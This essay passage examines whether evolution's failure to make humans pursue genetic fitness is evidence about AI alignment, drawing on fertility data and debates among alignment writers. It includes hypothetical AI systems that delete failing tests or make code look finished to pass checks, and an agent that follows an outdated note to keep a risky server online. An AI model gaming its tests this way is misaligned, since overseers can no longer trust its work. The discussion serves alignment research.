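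Birth rates are the obvious evidence for whether humans pursue fitness. The United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024* puts world fertility at 2.25 births per woman, down from 3.31 in 1990. A population needs slightly more than two births per woman to replace itself, because some children die young and slightly more boys than girls are born. The rate is below 2.1 in more than half of all countries, according to IISD's *Global population to peak this century*. The economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick argue that the world has probably fallen below replacement too. They put global fertility in 2026 at no more than 2.19 and the replacement rate at 2.20, but admit that measurement error could account for the difference, according to Qazinform's *Global fertility may have fallen below replacement level for the first time*.

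Some countries are far below that. Thailand's rate was 0.87 in 2025 and Colombia's was 1.01, by the same economists' figures. Singapore's was also 0.87, down from 1.24 a decade earlier, according to IntelliNews' *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time*. South Korea's fell to 0.72 in 2023 but was back up to 0.90 in the third quarter of 2026, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Births jump at record pace, putting fertility rate back in 0.9 range*. If the rate stayed at 0.90, each generation would be less than half the size of the one before.

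People today don't necessarily have fewer surviving children than their distant ancestors did. Human numbers barely grew for most of prehistory, so the average woman can't have had many more than two children who lived to reproduce. Women in foraging societies typically give birth five or six times, and nearly half of the children die before adulthood. Worldwide, the average woman today has a similar number of surviving children.

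The difference is how many children people could have raised. A forager with two surviving children usually couldn't have kept many more alive, whereas a couple in Singapore with one child could feed several, even if they had to give up a career or a larger flat. Women in the Hutterites, a religious farming community in North America, averaged about ten children each in the mid-twentieth century. Childless people can also spread their genes by helping relatives, but this can't explain much of the shortfall in countries where their siblings also have few children.

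### Status and children

The anthropologists who counted children in the 1970s and 1980s made a more specific prediction. William Irons, who worked among the Turkmen of Iran, proposed that people strive for whatever their society regards as success, and that this success usually brings more surviving offspring. If people adjust their behaviour to leave as many descendants as possible wherever they live, high-status people in modern cities should also use their advantages to have more children. If Symons was right, status should bring more children in societies like those of the past, but people elsewhere will seek it whether or not it brings more children.

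The best evidence on societies closer to those of the past comes from *Men's status and reproductive success in 33 nonindustrial societies* (von Rueden and Jaeggi, 2016), which combined 288 results from 46 studies. Each result related a form of male status, such as hunting skill, strength, wealth or political influence, to a measure of reproduction, such as the number of wives or surviving children. The overall correlation was 0.19, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.09 to 0.31. The square of that correlation, about 4%, is the share of the variation in men's reproduction that status statistically explains.

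Status mattered about as much among foragers as among gardeners and farmers who used ploughs or draught animals. Von Rueden and Jaeggi had expected it might matter less among foragers, many of whom share food widely and resist would-be chiefs. The figure was 0.18 for both foragers and these farmers, and 0.17 for gardeners. It was 0.29 for herders, but this was based on only 15 results. The kind of status also made little difference. In other primates, the link between a male's rank and his mating success was much stronger, at 0.80 on the study's transformed scale, or about 0.66 as an ordinary correlation.

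Von Rueden and Michael Gurven had earlier studied how status leads to more children in one small-scale society. According to UC Santa Barbara's summary of their findings, a high-ranking man could marry a younger wife and recruit more allies. In the larger study, status was likewise more closely related to how many children men had than to how many of those children died.

Even a weak link like this is enough for selection to favour status-seeking over many generations, if people differ genetically in how much they seek status. But it doesn't show that the men were trying to have children, since a proxy drive for status would produce the same correlation.

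The two predictions should differ in industrial societies. In 1986 the demographer Daniel Vining argued that the relationship reverses there, with better-off people tending to have fewer children. He called this the central theoretical problem of human sociobiology, the field that explained social behaviour by natural selection. Later research made his claim look too simple, at least for men. Von Rueden and Jaeggi cite several studies in which richer men have modestly more children, mostly because poorer men are more likely to have none. Martin Kolk's 2022 study used Swedish registers to add up the incomes of people born between 1940 and 1970 over most of their working lives. Men with higher disposable incomes had more children in every cohort. Among women, the relationship was negative in the older cohorts and gradually became positive in later ones.

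These findings correct Vining, but they don't show that anyone is maximizing fitness. A rich Swede could support far more children than the two or so he typically has. In 1993 Daniel Pérusse asked men in Quebec about their sexual partners and estimated how many conceptions would have resulted without contraception. Higher-status men had more of these potential conceptions, but not more actual children. We would expect this if men want both status and sex, and status still brings sex, but contraception prevents the additional births.

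### Whether small families pay off later

Having fewer children could still maximize fitness if those children did well enough to have more children themselves. The ornithologist David Lack argued in the 1940s that birds lay the number of eggs that yields the most surviving young, which is often fewer than they could lay, because parents can't feed an overcrowded nest. Modern parents might be doing something similar when they pay for one child's education instead of raising four children with less schooling.

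Hillard Kaplan and colleagues tested this in 1995 with interviews of 7,107 men in Albuquerque, New Mexico. Children from larger families did get less schooling and earn less, as the hypothesis requires. But this didn't reduce those children's own fertility enough to offset the larger family size, so men with more children still had more grandchildren.

In 2012, Anna Goodman, Ilona Koupil and David Lawson published a study of 14,000 people born in Sweden between 1915 and 1929 and their descendants over four generations. Descendants of people who had few children did better at school and earned more, especially if the family was already well off. But they didn't have more children themselves, and having fewer children in the first generation strongly predicted fewer later descendants.

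Neither study can rule out a fitness benefit that appears much later. Sweden had no famine in those generations, and inherited wealth might save a family line in a disaster that occurs once in several centuries. But the argument that small families maximize fitness now depends on benefits that nobody has observed.

### Sperm and egg donation

Sperm donation is a nearly ideal test of whether men want to maximize their fitness. A child conceived with donated sperm carries half of the donor's genes, just as a child he raises does, and other people pay for its upbringing. Donating brings him no sex, family life or admiration, so he has little reason to do it except money, kindness or a wish for descendants. Symons joked in 1987 that if men really wanted to maximize their fitness, they would compete fiercely to donate to sperm banks, and the banks would have to stop male employees from substituting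 their own sperm.

Most men show no interest in donating sperm, and even among those who apply, enthusiasm is limited. Allan Pacey and colleagues followed 11,712 men who applied to a large sperm bank in Denmark and the United States in 2018 and 2019. Fewer than 4% became donors, and more than half dropped out by not replying, missing an appointment or not returning a questionnaire. Health checks and sperm quality excluded many of the others, so the number of donors understates how many men are willing. Many countries also limit how many families one donor can help. Still, a man who cared above all about spreading his genes would complete the application.

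Egg donation is more demanding, usually requiring a couple of weeks of hormone injections followed by a minor operation. Few women volunteer, and most people would not find their reluctance puzzling. Yet donating eggs is a way to have a genetic child with far less effort than pregnancy and eighteen years of care.

A few people do behave as Symons imagined. Jonathan Meijer, a Dutch sperm donor, had fathered at least 550 children by 2023, when a court ordered him to stop donating. Donald Cline, a fertility doctor in Indiana, secretly used his own sperm on patients and fathered more than 90. People find these cases shocking. Nobody knows whether either man was thinking about his genes.

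### Eight billion people as a sign of success

Writers on AI usually discuss this evidence in terms of alignment, meaning how well a system's goals match those of whoever or whatever produced it. Cannell (2023), in *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*, accepts that most individuals don't try to maximize their fitness, but considers this a detail of evolution's design. He thinks only a species' score matters, which he takes to be roughly the number of copies of the genes that define it, and he puts humanity's score at more than 10,000 times that of a typical great ape species. The arithmetic is about right, since there are more than eight billion people and perhaps a few hundred thousand chimpanzees.

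Cannell adds that if intelligence commonly led a species to stop reproducing, we should find the ruins of other intelligent species that died out. The absence of such ruins is weak evidence, because humans are the only species known to have built a technological civilization. Very few others may ever have become intelligent enough to face the problem.

Critics under his post replied that success in natural selection is measured by the relative frequency of genes within a population, not by the size of the species, and that the two can move in opposite directions. One critic, writing as TekhneMakre, described a gene that helps its carriers slightly but harms the whole species as it becomes common.

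Suppose carriers of such a gene always have 1% more offspring than non-carriers, but everyone's offspring fall by 10% once all individuals carry it. In an asexual species with a previously stable population, the gene spreads until everyone has it. Each individual then leaves $0.9 \times 1.01 = 0.909$ offspring on average, and after ten more generations the population has shrunk by more than 60%, even though carriers always did better than non-carriers. A gene with the opposite effects would have disappeared, although the species would have grown if everyone had carried it.

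Cannell replied that species and local groups also multiply or die out, so selection acts at those levels too and tends to produce defences against destructive genes. TekhneMakre agreed that such selection exists but said that nearly all the selection that shaped humans took place among genes within one gene pool. Most biologists hold this view, and it means that the size of the human population is poor evidence about whether humans pursue what selection favoured. Most of the population growth also came in the last 10,000 years, after people invented farming and later medicine. People wanted food and health, and the population grew as a result.

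Counting copies is also difficult because someone has to decide what to count. A commenter who agreed with Cannell proposed total body mass, but cattle outrank humans on that measure because people breed them for meat. Tailcalled's 2024 post *Evolution's selection target depends on your weighting* points out that evolution also made bacteria and trees, and that humans are a small part of life by many measures. Cannell thinks such details don't matter as long as humans count as a success on any reasonable measure. But if anyone can choose the measure after seeing the result, it can't test whether the process hit its target.

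In a longer dialogue, *Are humans misaligned with evolution?* (2023), Cannell and TekhneMakre disagreed about what sperm donation shows. Cannell saw prolific donors, and doctors who risked prison to father children, as proof that some people strongly pursue fitness. He added that most individuals in many species never reproduce, and that evolution needs such failures to make progress. TekhneMakre answered that what matters is whether someone who fails to reproduce could easily have succeeded by trying, and contrasted a male seal that tries but loses every fight with a man who doesn't try because he never thinks of visiting a sperm bank.

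Cannell also argued that no brain running on 20 watts could calculate how each act affects the spread of its genes, so any successful design would have to pursue proxies. The argument fits the economists' models and the foraging experiments, but it doesn't explain why people keep following proxy drives when the calculation is easy, as it is with sperm donation.

His comparison between humanity and AI also depends on there being many individuals. In a large population, individual deviations can average out, so a species may prosper even if hardly any of its members care about fitness. Cannell therefore expects a world with many competing AI systems to be fairly safe. He concedes that the comparison fails if a single system takes over, which he thinks is unlikely. He likens that case to one medieval person gaining magical power over the world, and gives only a 50% to 90% chance that the result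 would still be good for human genes.

### Whether fitness was ever the target

Kaj Sotala objects to an earlier step in the argument, the claim that evolution optimized humans for fitness in the way a developer might train a network to classify pictures. In *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target* (2023), he argues that evolution selected for particular traits, and that fitness measures how strongly it did so.

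He imagines breeding light-coloured moths. Of 100 moths, he lets all 36 of the lightest breed, along with 36 of the 48 intermediate ones and 8 of the 16 darkest. If each breeding moth contributes 100 gametes, the allele for lightness goes from 120 copies to 5,400, a fitness of 45, and the allele for darkness goes from 80 copies to 2,600, a fitness of 32.5. The breeder was selecting for lightness, and the fitness figures measure how much he favoured it. It would be odd to say that he was selecting for fitness. The equations are the same if birds do the selecting. *Concepts of fitness and selection* had already made a similar argument, that each of four common definitions of fitness can be understood as measuring the intensity of selection.

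In nature, the favoured trait can also change or even reverse. Dark moths spread in England when soot blackened the trees, and light ones came back when the air got cleaner. Some bacteria produce a toxin and its antidote. Once all the survivors are immune, making the toxin wastes energy, so selection removes it. The antidote then becomes useless and disappears, which makes the toxin useful again. Selection can even lower average fitness. A bush that grows a trunk shades its neighbours and spreads, but when every bush has become a tree, they all use energy to grow wood instead of fruit.

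One commenter accepted nearly all of these biological facts but still disagreed, arguing that breeding differs from natural selection. A moth breeder first chooses a colour, and that choice determines each allele's fitness. In the wild, the surroundings determine which colour helps moths survive and reproduce, and that colour becomes more common. The reversals of colour therefore have a common explanation, and reproduction describes what selection favours better than any list of colours does. This reply seems right. Sotala is correct that evolution has no fixed aim, but the first premise needs only a consistent rule for which genes spread, and differences in reproduction provide one.

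Sotala also objects to the common suggestion that evolution relied on the desire for sex to produce children and that contraception then broke the connection. Sex alone never produced surviving children, because a baby dies unless someone looks after it for years. People also needed a desire to care for children. Sotala thinks they have a separate desire to have children too, but the evidence for that is weaker than he suggests.

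He also points out that people limited their families long before modern contraception. Aché foragers in Paraguay killed about a fifth of their children, and among the Ayoreo of Bolivia, 54 of 141 recorded births ended in infanticide. Foragers who have to carry small children from camp to camp want fewer of them, while farmers who can put children to work want more. Sotala concludes that evolution gave people many desires and a complicated way of weighing them, and that this system still works as it always has. Hanson suggests that wealth is returning people to the habits of foragers, which would make small families a normal response to modern conditions.

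However, infanticide among foragers may have served fitness, because a mother who tried to carry two infants could lose both. The Albuquerque and Swedish studies tested for a comparable benefit from small families today and found none. The desires and the way people weigh them may well be old, as Sotala says, but they no longer have the same effect on reproduction, which is what the argument from evolution implies about proxy drives.

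Sotala also cites a 2022 survey in which 22% of people neither had children nor wanted any, and stresses the other 78%. Some of that 78% may have been undecided, but most people do want children. Wanting one or two is still very different from wanting as many descendants as possible.

### What the two sides disagree about

In the discussion that followed, Sotala distinguished two versions of the argument. The weak version, which he accepts, is that a drive keeps doing whatever it does when conditions change, regardless of why it evolved, so we can't assume that a goal we train into an AI will keep producing the results we intended. The strong version is that the human case gives us good reason to expect an AI's behaviour to depart unrecognizably from its training goal. He rejects this because people still pursue mostly the same things as their ancestors. The commenter replied that he had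 only ever meant the weak version, and that it was enough to justify worry.

Soares's case rests on trade-offs. He asks whether you would let someone replace your enjoyment of beautiful scenery with a reasoning module that finds safe places with plenty of food more reliably. In case losing that enjoyment would make you duller company and less attractive to mates, he adds an increase in attractiveness that exactly makes up for it. Someone who cared only about fitness would accept, but Soares expects most people to refuse.

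Such refusals are good evidence about what people value, but much weaker evidence about how well human drives serve reproduction. The people in Rayo and Robson's model leave more descendants by enjoying scenery for its own sake, and they would refuse too. Soares accepts that no small change to human psychology is likely to raise fitness dramatically, since evolution would probably have found such a change already. That reasoning is more convincing for ancestral conditions than for modern ones, such as access to sperm banks.

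Cannell's claim that humans are a success is therefore compatible with Soares's claim that they don't maximize fitness, because Cannell is describing the size of the population and Soares is describing what individual people aim for. By the end of the dialogue, TekhneMakre had stopped calling humans "misaligned with evolution", because evolution has no preferences to be misaligned with. He proposed "selection-misaligned" instead, for cases where a process selects strongly for one thing and produces a planner that pursues another. The new term avoids the dispute over wording and leaves the argument about AI as strong as before.

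Some of the disagreement is about facts. Nobody knows how strong the desire for children would be without social expectations, or whether low fertility will last. Several commenters on Cannell's post expect fertility to rise again, because people who want large families will pass on whatever genes contribute to that wish. The breeder's equation gives a rough estimate of the speed. If women average 1.5 children, and family sizes vary about as much as they would by chance, then counting each mother once per child raises the average to 2.5, so $S$ is 1. With a heritability of 0.2, fertility would rise by 0.2 children per generation. World fertility fell by about five times as much in roughly one generation after 1990, so culture and economics can easily outweigh this kind of selection for a long time.

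## Whether selection over genomes resembles training a network

Critics also dispute the comparison between natural selection and training a network, because selection never adjusts behaviour directly. It changes genes, the genes build a brain that learns, and learning produces much of what people do.

### Two loops and one loop

The arrangement in humans is a case of bilevel optimization, in which an outer loop scores only the result of an inner one:

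$$\max_g \; \mathbb{E}_E\big[F(\theta_0, \dots, \theta_T)\big] \quad \text{where} \quad \theta_{t+1} = \theta_t + u_g\big(\theta_t, x_t, r_g(x_t)\big)$$

Here $g$ is the genome, $\theta_t$ is the set of connections in a person's brain at time $t$, and $x_t$ is what happens to her at that time. Her genome builds both the reward function, $r_g$, and the learning rule, $u_g$, which turns experience and reward into changes in the connections. $F$ is her fitness over a whole life in environment $E$. The "max" overstates what natural selection does, since it tends to raise fitness but rarely finds the best genome. Singh and colleagues' definition of the best reward function is a special case in which the learning rule is fixed and only the reward function varies.

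Fitness appears only in the outer problem. Learning follows $r_g$, whether or not the things that $r_g$ rewards still lead to children.

Ordinary training of a network needs only one line:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t + \alpha \, \nabla_\theta J(\theta_t)$$

$J$ is the score the developers chose and $\alpha$ is the size of each step. The score contributes to every change in the weights, and those same weights produce the behaviour.

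Suppose a genome sets a number, $w$, for how rewarding sweetness is, and a person's craving for each sweet food grows in proportion to $w$. Each extra unit of $w$ adds 3 to her fitness by making her eat more honey, but subtracts 1 by making her eat more of a sweet fruit that lowers fertility years later. The net effect is +2, so selection will increase $w$, strengthening both cravings. Selection can separate them only if some mutation builds a detector that distinguishes the fruit from honey. Someone training a network to choose foods could penalise it for choosing the fruit. A network's weights also affect many behaviours at once, so the correction might disturb something else, but gradient descent has billions of weights to adjust.

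### The genome and the brain it builds

The human genome has about 3.1 billion letters, or roughly 0.8 gigabytes at two bits each. An adult brain has roughly $10^{14}$ synapses, the connections between neurons. Storing just one bit for each would take 12.5 terabytes, about 16,000 times the size of the genome. In 2015 Thomas Bartol and colleagues estimated from rat tissue that a synapse's strength can store about 4.7 bits, which would make the ratio about 75,000. Chris Rands and colleagues estimated in 2014 that selection currently preserves only about 8% of the genome, or some 60 megabytes.

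The genome is too small to list the brain's connections one by one, so selection has to work through general rules for growth and learning. Such rules can still determine a lot of behaviour, because even a short one such as "connect each cell to its neighbours" can produce billions of connections. A foal, for example, walks within hours of birth, with very little time to learn how.

Training code is similarly small compared with the network it produces. Andrej Karpathy's nanoGPT, a program for training a small language model, has about 600 lines, or 30 kilobytes, not counting the software libraries it uses. The weights of the smallest GPT-2 model, which it can reproduce, take up 500 megabytes. The ratio is again about 16,000. The exact match is a coincidence, but the similar gap in size illustrates why some critics compare the genome to code rather than to weights. The neuroscience and AI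 researcher Steven Byrnes proposes this comparison in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* (2021; AGI is artificial general intelligence). He compares learning over a lifetime to training, an adult to a trained network, and evolution to the engineers who write the code.

### Pope's objection

The AI researcher Quintin Pope built a detailed argument on this structure in his April 2023 essay, *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*. The "sharp left turn" is a predicted moment when an AI system's abilities suddenly spread to many new areas but its good behaviour does not. People who expect this often cite humans, who built civilization very quickly by evolutionary standards and whose behaviour drifted away from promoting their genetic fitness as they did so.

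Pope starts with how much learning happens between one step of selection and the next. If a brain makes two updates a second, which he considers a conservative guess, it makes about 1.2 billion in 20 years, all without selection intervening. When the person dies, everything she learned is lost unless she taught it to someone, and selection takes one small step. Once people could teach each other well, passing on even 1/10,000 of what each generation learned was enough for culture to advance some 100,000 times faster than genes. Pope thinks this explains the sudden rise of human abilities. He doesn't expect a similar jump in AI, because developers don't discard billions of learning steps for each one they keep.

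A woman born in 1995 has nearly the same reward function as her distant ancestors, but she learned nothing in their environment. She has been learning and forming goals in a world of supermarkets and phones since birth. Pope therefore regards ancient and modern people as two separate training runs, whereas other writers often treat humans as one system trained in the ancestral environment and deployed in the modern world. Two systems trained on different data usually differ more than one system does when it moves to new surroundings. If Pope is right, comparing ancient and modern behaviour would lead us to overestimate how much an AI's behaviour will change after training.

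Pope concludes that lifetime learning is the better comparison, and that it makes the standard examples unsurprising. In his account, people like ice cream because they ate some, their reward circuits responded, and they became more inclined to eat it again. He infers that developers should avoid rewarding an AI for bad actions. He admits that this may be hard, since developers often use learned reward functions and don't know exactly what those functions reward.

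He says developers could repeat what happened in evolution only by building a learner whose reward function leaves out what they want, putting billions of times more optimization into it than into the outer loop, and then never intervening. He compares this to a car company that uses landmines as hubcaps. Other carmakers would learn little from its cars exploding.

### Adults who took up the pill

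If modern behaviour departs from fitness because people grow up with modern things, then an invention should have less effect on people who first meet it as adults. The contraceptive pill lets us test this. The US government approved it for contraception in 1960. In a national survey in late 1965, Norman Ryder and Charles Westoff found that about a quarter of married women under 45 had used it. A 30-year-old in that survey was 25 when the pill arrived, so she had done most of her learning before then. American fertility fell from 3.65 births per woman in 1960 to 2.91 in 1965 and 2.48 in 1970.

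The pill can't account for all of that decline, which began in the late 1950s. Many people already limited births, and the pill gave them a better way to do it. In a 1955 survey, about 70% of white wives aged 18 to 39 had already used some form of contraception, and fertility had been around 2.2 children per woman in the mid-1930s.

Japan legalized abortion in 1948 and soon extended the grounds for it, and fertility fell from 4.54 births per woman in 1947 to 2.04 in 1957. Ten years is too short for a new set of parents who grew up differently to replace the old one, since most women who had children in 1957 had been at least 15 in 1947.

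Behaviour can therefore move away from fitness without any new training runs. The adults who took up the pill wanted it because they knew it would serve wishes they already had, so they didn't have to learn to like it through reward. In this respect they resemble a trained AI system that gains access to a new tool and uses it for the goals it already has.

However, the pill let a woman have sex without getting pregnant, and both outcomes fitted what she had learned to want. Her behaviour in the new situation still served the rewards she had learned from very well. It departed only from fitness, which had never played any part in her learning. So Pope's distinction between training runs matters less than he suggests, but the pill is still weak evidence about whether a learner will abandon what it learned from its own reward. It is much better evidence that a reward function that matches its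 designer's aims only under familiar conditions can lead to unwanted behaviour as soon as new options appear, even if the learner has learned exactly what it was rewarded for.

### What people learn to want from reward

If lifetime learning is the right comparison, we need to know what it leads people to want. Alex Turner developed an answer with help from Pope in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), using the example of a person who goes out for pizza with friends. The taste releases reward in her brain, and credit assignment then strengthens the thoughts and decisions that led to it, which were mostly about the friends, the shop and the pizza. She comes to like going out for pizza, but she doesn't come to pursue reward for its own sake unless she was thinking about reward at the time.

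Turner expects something similar from a robot whose trainer presses a reward button whenever it puts trash in a can. The robot should come to care about putting trash away. If it later works out what the button does, it will realize that pressing the button would train it to care about buttons, and that it would then put away less trash. Turner thinks people rarely wirehead (stimulate their own reward system directly) for much the same reason. Someone can know that cocaine would be very rewarding and still refuse it, because addiction would ruin other things they have learned to care about.

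Some people argue that because training selects for systems that get high reward, it must produce systems that want reward. Turner replies that natural selection selected for fitness but didn't produce creatures that want fitness. His reply is consistent with Pope's criticism of the analogy, because he needs evolution only as a counterexample.

Turner's argument applies mainly to policy gradient methods, which strengthen actions without predicting their consequences. The forum post *when is reward ever the optimization target* reports an objection from the writer gwern that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. For example, a program that searches for the plan with the highest predicted reward does pursue reward, to the extent that its predictions are accurate. People also make plans, and Turner guesses that most people, unless they were very hungry,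 would choose the pleasure of pizza without the pizza over pizza without the pleasure. In a later essay, he conceded that language models are trained on text about reward before their reinforcement learning begins, so reinforcement learning could strengthen thoughts about reward from the start. He still expects that they won't become mainly reward-seeking.

According to Turner, a learner forms goals from whatever regularly came before its reward. These goals are also proxies, but for the reward function, which developers can change, rather than for a distant outcome like fitness.

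Lifetime learning also gives researchers billions of cases to study, while human intelligence evolved only once. For instance, parents often try to pass on their values. In a 2016 Pew Research Center survey, about four in five Americans raised by two Protestant parents were still Protestant, and about three in five of those raised by two Catholic parents were still Catholic. These figures are hard to apply to AI. Developers have more control than parents, who can't redesign a child's primary rewards or choose everything the child reads. But a child starts with the same kinds of drives as its parents, including a sensitivity to other people's approval, and an AI system may not.

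### Three ways to map evolution onto AI

The dispute is partly about which parts of the two processes correspond. Three mappings are common, and each leads to a different prediction.

| Counterpart of the genome | Counterpart of a lifetime | What the mapping predicts |
|---|---|---|
| The network's weights | Running the trained network | The system pursues proxies for its training score, and the mismatch grows as it gains options |
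| The developers' reward function and training code | Training the network | The system values what led to reward in training, so the outcome depends on what developers reward |
| The network's weights | Learning during use | The system forms some of its goals during use, and training shapes those only indirectly |

Yudkowsky and Soares rely on a mapping in which weights are like genes and the trained system simply runs. If developers train an AI system to write software by rewarding it when its code passes tests, then under this mapping we should expect it to acquire a drive for something that usually went along with passing, such as making code look finished. The mapping correctly treats the genome and the weights as the things the optimizer changes, but it leaves out the inner loop that Pope thinks explains human drives.

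If the developers' reward function is like the genome, a system's behaviour depends on what they actually reward. A system that sometimes gets credit for deleting a failing test will learn to delete tests, and it should stop if its developers notice and correct the reward. This comparison is realistic about learning from reward, but less helpful about how reward functions arise, because engineers, unlike selection, can reason about their designs.

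Learning during use matters when a system works on one project for weeks. Suppose it keeps notes, and early on it writes that a server must stay online. The note is sensible at the time, but the system keeps following it after the server becomes a security risk. Training rewarded good results on earlier projects and taught the system to take notes and act on them. It never rewarded or penalized the aim of keeping this server online, just as selection never acted on anyone's wish to play chess.

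In 2016 Jane Wang and colleagues demonstrated a simple form of this kind of learning. They trained a network on many small gambling tasks in which it had to discover which of two options gave more reward. When they fixed its weights and gave it new tasks, it still tried both options and settled on the better one, so training had given it a learning procedure that worked without further changes to the weights. But the network received each reward as an input, and its training score was the sum of those rewards. The learning procedure therefore had the same target as the training that produced it, whereas human learning doesn't target the fitness that evolution selects for.

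All three mappings can apply to one system. A company might choose a reward function, train weights with it, and then let the trained system learn during deployment.

### Replies to Pope

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, replied that understanding why something happened doesn't make it worthless as evidence. He argued that if humans had deliberately maximized their fitness, everyone would have taken this as good news about AI, so the opposite result must be at least slightly bad news.

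This is correct, but the evidence may be very weak. Suppose someone gives even odds to two hypotheses, that training tends to produce proxies and that it tends to produce the intended goal. She thinks there was a 95% chance that humans would diverge from fitness under the first hypothesis and, because of the two-loop structure, still an 80% chance under the second. Learning that humans did diverge raises her confidence in the first hypothesis only from 50% to 54%. Learning that they had not would have lowered it to 20%. Pope's argument about the two loops is a reason to put the second probability close to the first, but the divergence is still some evidence unless the two are equal.

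Mowshowitz also accepts, for the sake of argument, that every person is a new training run, but he doesn't find this reassuring. It would mean that a learner's goals depend heavily on its data, abilities and training conditions. Developers keep training more capable systems on new data with new methods, so one model's good behaviour is only limited evidence of how the next will behave. He also thinks Pope's conditions for repeating evolution's failure are too strict. An inner learner doesn't need billions of times more optimization than the outer loop to escape that loop's influence, and nobody has to create it on purpose.

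Byrnes agrees with Pope that evolution is the wrong comparison but draws a less optimistic conclusion. In a later essay he imagines Ev, a demigod who designed the human brain 100,000 years ago and wanted people to have high fitness. She gave them a powerful ability to learn and sensible innate drives, tested them in Africa, and left them alone until 2025. When she returns, she finds people playing video games indoors and taking drugs to suppress the hunger she designed. In this story the genome has a designer and the lifetime is training, as the critics prefer, but the results still surprise her.

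Ev didn't check on people for 100,000 years, whereas developers can test a system, watch it work and retrain it. Byrnes considers this difference important but doubts that testing and retraining will be enough. He expects advanced systems to keep discovering new ideas and options, and designers can't test how a system will respond to an option nobody has thought of. The surprises in his story come from human history, so the story doesn't show how often designers who monitor and retrain their systems would be surprised.

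The dialogue *The Standard Analogy*, by Zack Davis, considers animal breeding, which combines natural selection's methods with a designer's intentions. The optimistic speaker, Simplicia, points out that breeders wanted loyal dogs and meaty livestock and largely got them. Her opponent, Doomimir, counters that when experimenters selected insects for small populations, the insects ate larvae instead of breeding less. Doomimir adds that breeding from the hens that lay the most eggs in a shared coop can produce aggressive hens that make their neighbours less productive. Simplicia replies that a breeder who had thought carefully about the selection pressure could have foreseen such results.

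An experiment with hens supports her. William Muir kept hens in family groups and selected whole groups by how well they did together, rather than selecting the best individual layers. He reported in 1996 that yearly deaths in the selected line's shared cages fell from 68% to 8.8% in two generations. Changing the selection criterion had quickly removed much of the harm from fighting. But breeders already knew the hens were killing each other, and Doomimir worries more about systems that look well behaved in every situation their trainers can observe.

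Breeding also depends on what each animal learns during its life. In 1961 Daniel Freedman and colleagues described puppies that grew up in a large field with almost no human contact. Those that first met people at 14 weeks were afraid of them and remained hard to tame. Thousands of years of selection had made dogs quick to become attached to people, but each puppy still needed the right experience at the right age. The success of breeding loyal dogs is therefore evidence about the outer loop of selection and the inner loop of learning working together, rather than about selection alone.

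### How far AI development has acquired two loops

Pope's objection describes the usual way of training a network, and developers could adopt other ways, such as searching automatically for learning algorithms. Byrnes argued in 2021 that they would have little reason to. In his view, automated search works best for programs that take little compute to run and are too complicated for people to write, such as one that recognizes trucks in photographs. Learning algorithms depend on a few fairly simple principles, and testing one takes a lot of compute because it means training something with it. He noted that people had invented every well-known learning algorithm and that, as far as he knew, none found by automated search had matched the best human designs.

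That last claim is out of date. In *Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms*, published in *Nature* in 2025, Junhyuk Oh and colleagues at Google DeepMind used an outer loop to find the learning rule. Agents played video games while a second network determined how each agent changed in response to its experience. The outer loop then adjusted the second network to raise the agents' scores. The rule developed on 57 Atari games beat the leading human-designed rules on those games and also worked well on games not used to develop it. The agents made some predictions whose meaning nobody had specified, and the researchers had to study them afterwards to learn their purpose.

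This is a two-level process, but it lacks the difference between inner reward and outer criterion that gave people proxy drives. The agents learned from the game score, and the outer loop judged the learning rule by the same score. In the notation above, $u_g$ came from a search, while $r_g$ and $F$ were the same. The agents also made only about 20 updates for each adjustment of the rule, compared with 1.2 billion in evolution.

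Automated reward design is closer to evolution in this respect. In Eureka, a system introduced by Yecheng Jason Ma and colleagues in 2023, a language model writes reward functions for simulated robots as short programs. Eureka trains a robot on each one, measures how well it does the task, and prompts the language model for improved versions. Its rewards beat those written by human experts on 83% of 29 tasks. The robot learns only from the written reward and never receives the task score used to judge it, just as people never receive fitness as a learning signal. But a developer can read the winning program and reject it if it rewards something odd. The reward schedules that Nadelsticher Ruvalcaba evolved have the same two-level structure, in which one process selects the rewards and another learns from them.

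SEAL, a 2025 system by Adam Zweiger, Jyothish Pari and colleagues, puts one training loop inside another. In the inner loop, a language model reads a passage, writes its own study notes and updates its weights by training on them. The outer loop rewards the kinds of notes that led to better answers. When the model had to answer questions without seeing the passage again, its accuracy was about 33% after training on the passage alone and 47% with SEAL. The test measured only the accuracy of the answers, not other effects of the retraining.

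Reinforcement learning on long reasoning problems creates a weaker version of the same structure without changing any weights during the attempt. A model may write tens of thousands of words, try several approaches and abandon most of them before it receives one score for its final answer. In the basic policy gradient method, though, that score changes the probability of every word the model wrote. Selection has no comparable way to adjust the individual decisions an organism made during its life.

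Agents that keep learning after release would fit the evolutionary pattern better, especially if they changed their own weights for months while their developers scored only the finished work. One practical obstacle is forgetting. The model in SEAL tended to forget earlier passages as it learned new ones. Many AI agents avoid this problem by keeping their weights fixed and storing what they learn as written notes, which developers can read and delete.

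## Differences in signal, search, prior knowledge and supervision

Training a network directly on a score, with no second loop inside it, still differs from natural selection. Developers can give feedback far more often than births and deaths do, and gradient descent calculates its changes instead of relying on useful mutations to occur by chance. The network usually starts with a lot of information about what its developers want, and the developers can look at the results and step in. Critics of the evolutionary argument treat each difference as a reason to expect fewer proxies.

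### One result for 10,000 tokens

Language models read and write text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. When developers train a model to solve mathematics problems or write software, they often check only its final answer. As *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* explains, they sample problems, let the model write complete responses, give each one a single score and try to raise the average score.

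A common policy gradient method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), has the model attempt the same problem several times and compares the results. Leaving out a rule that limits the size of each step, an attempt of $T$ tokens changes the weights in proportion to

$$\frac{\hat{A}}{T} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}), \qquad \hat{A} = \frac{r - \bar{r}}{s}$$

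Here $x$ is the problem, $y_t$ is the token at position $t$, and $y_{<t}$ is everything the model wrote before it. The attempt's reward is $r$, and $\bar{r}$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in its group. The advantage, $\hat{A}$, is positive if the attempt did better than the group's average. It has no subscript $t$ because GRPO applies the same advantage to every token in an attempt, as *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* (Ba, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) explains.

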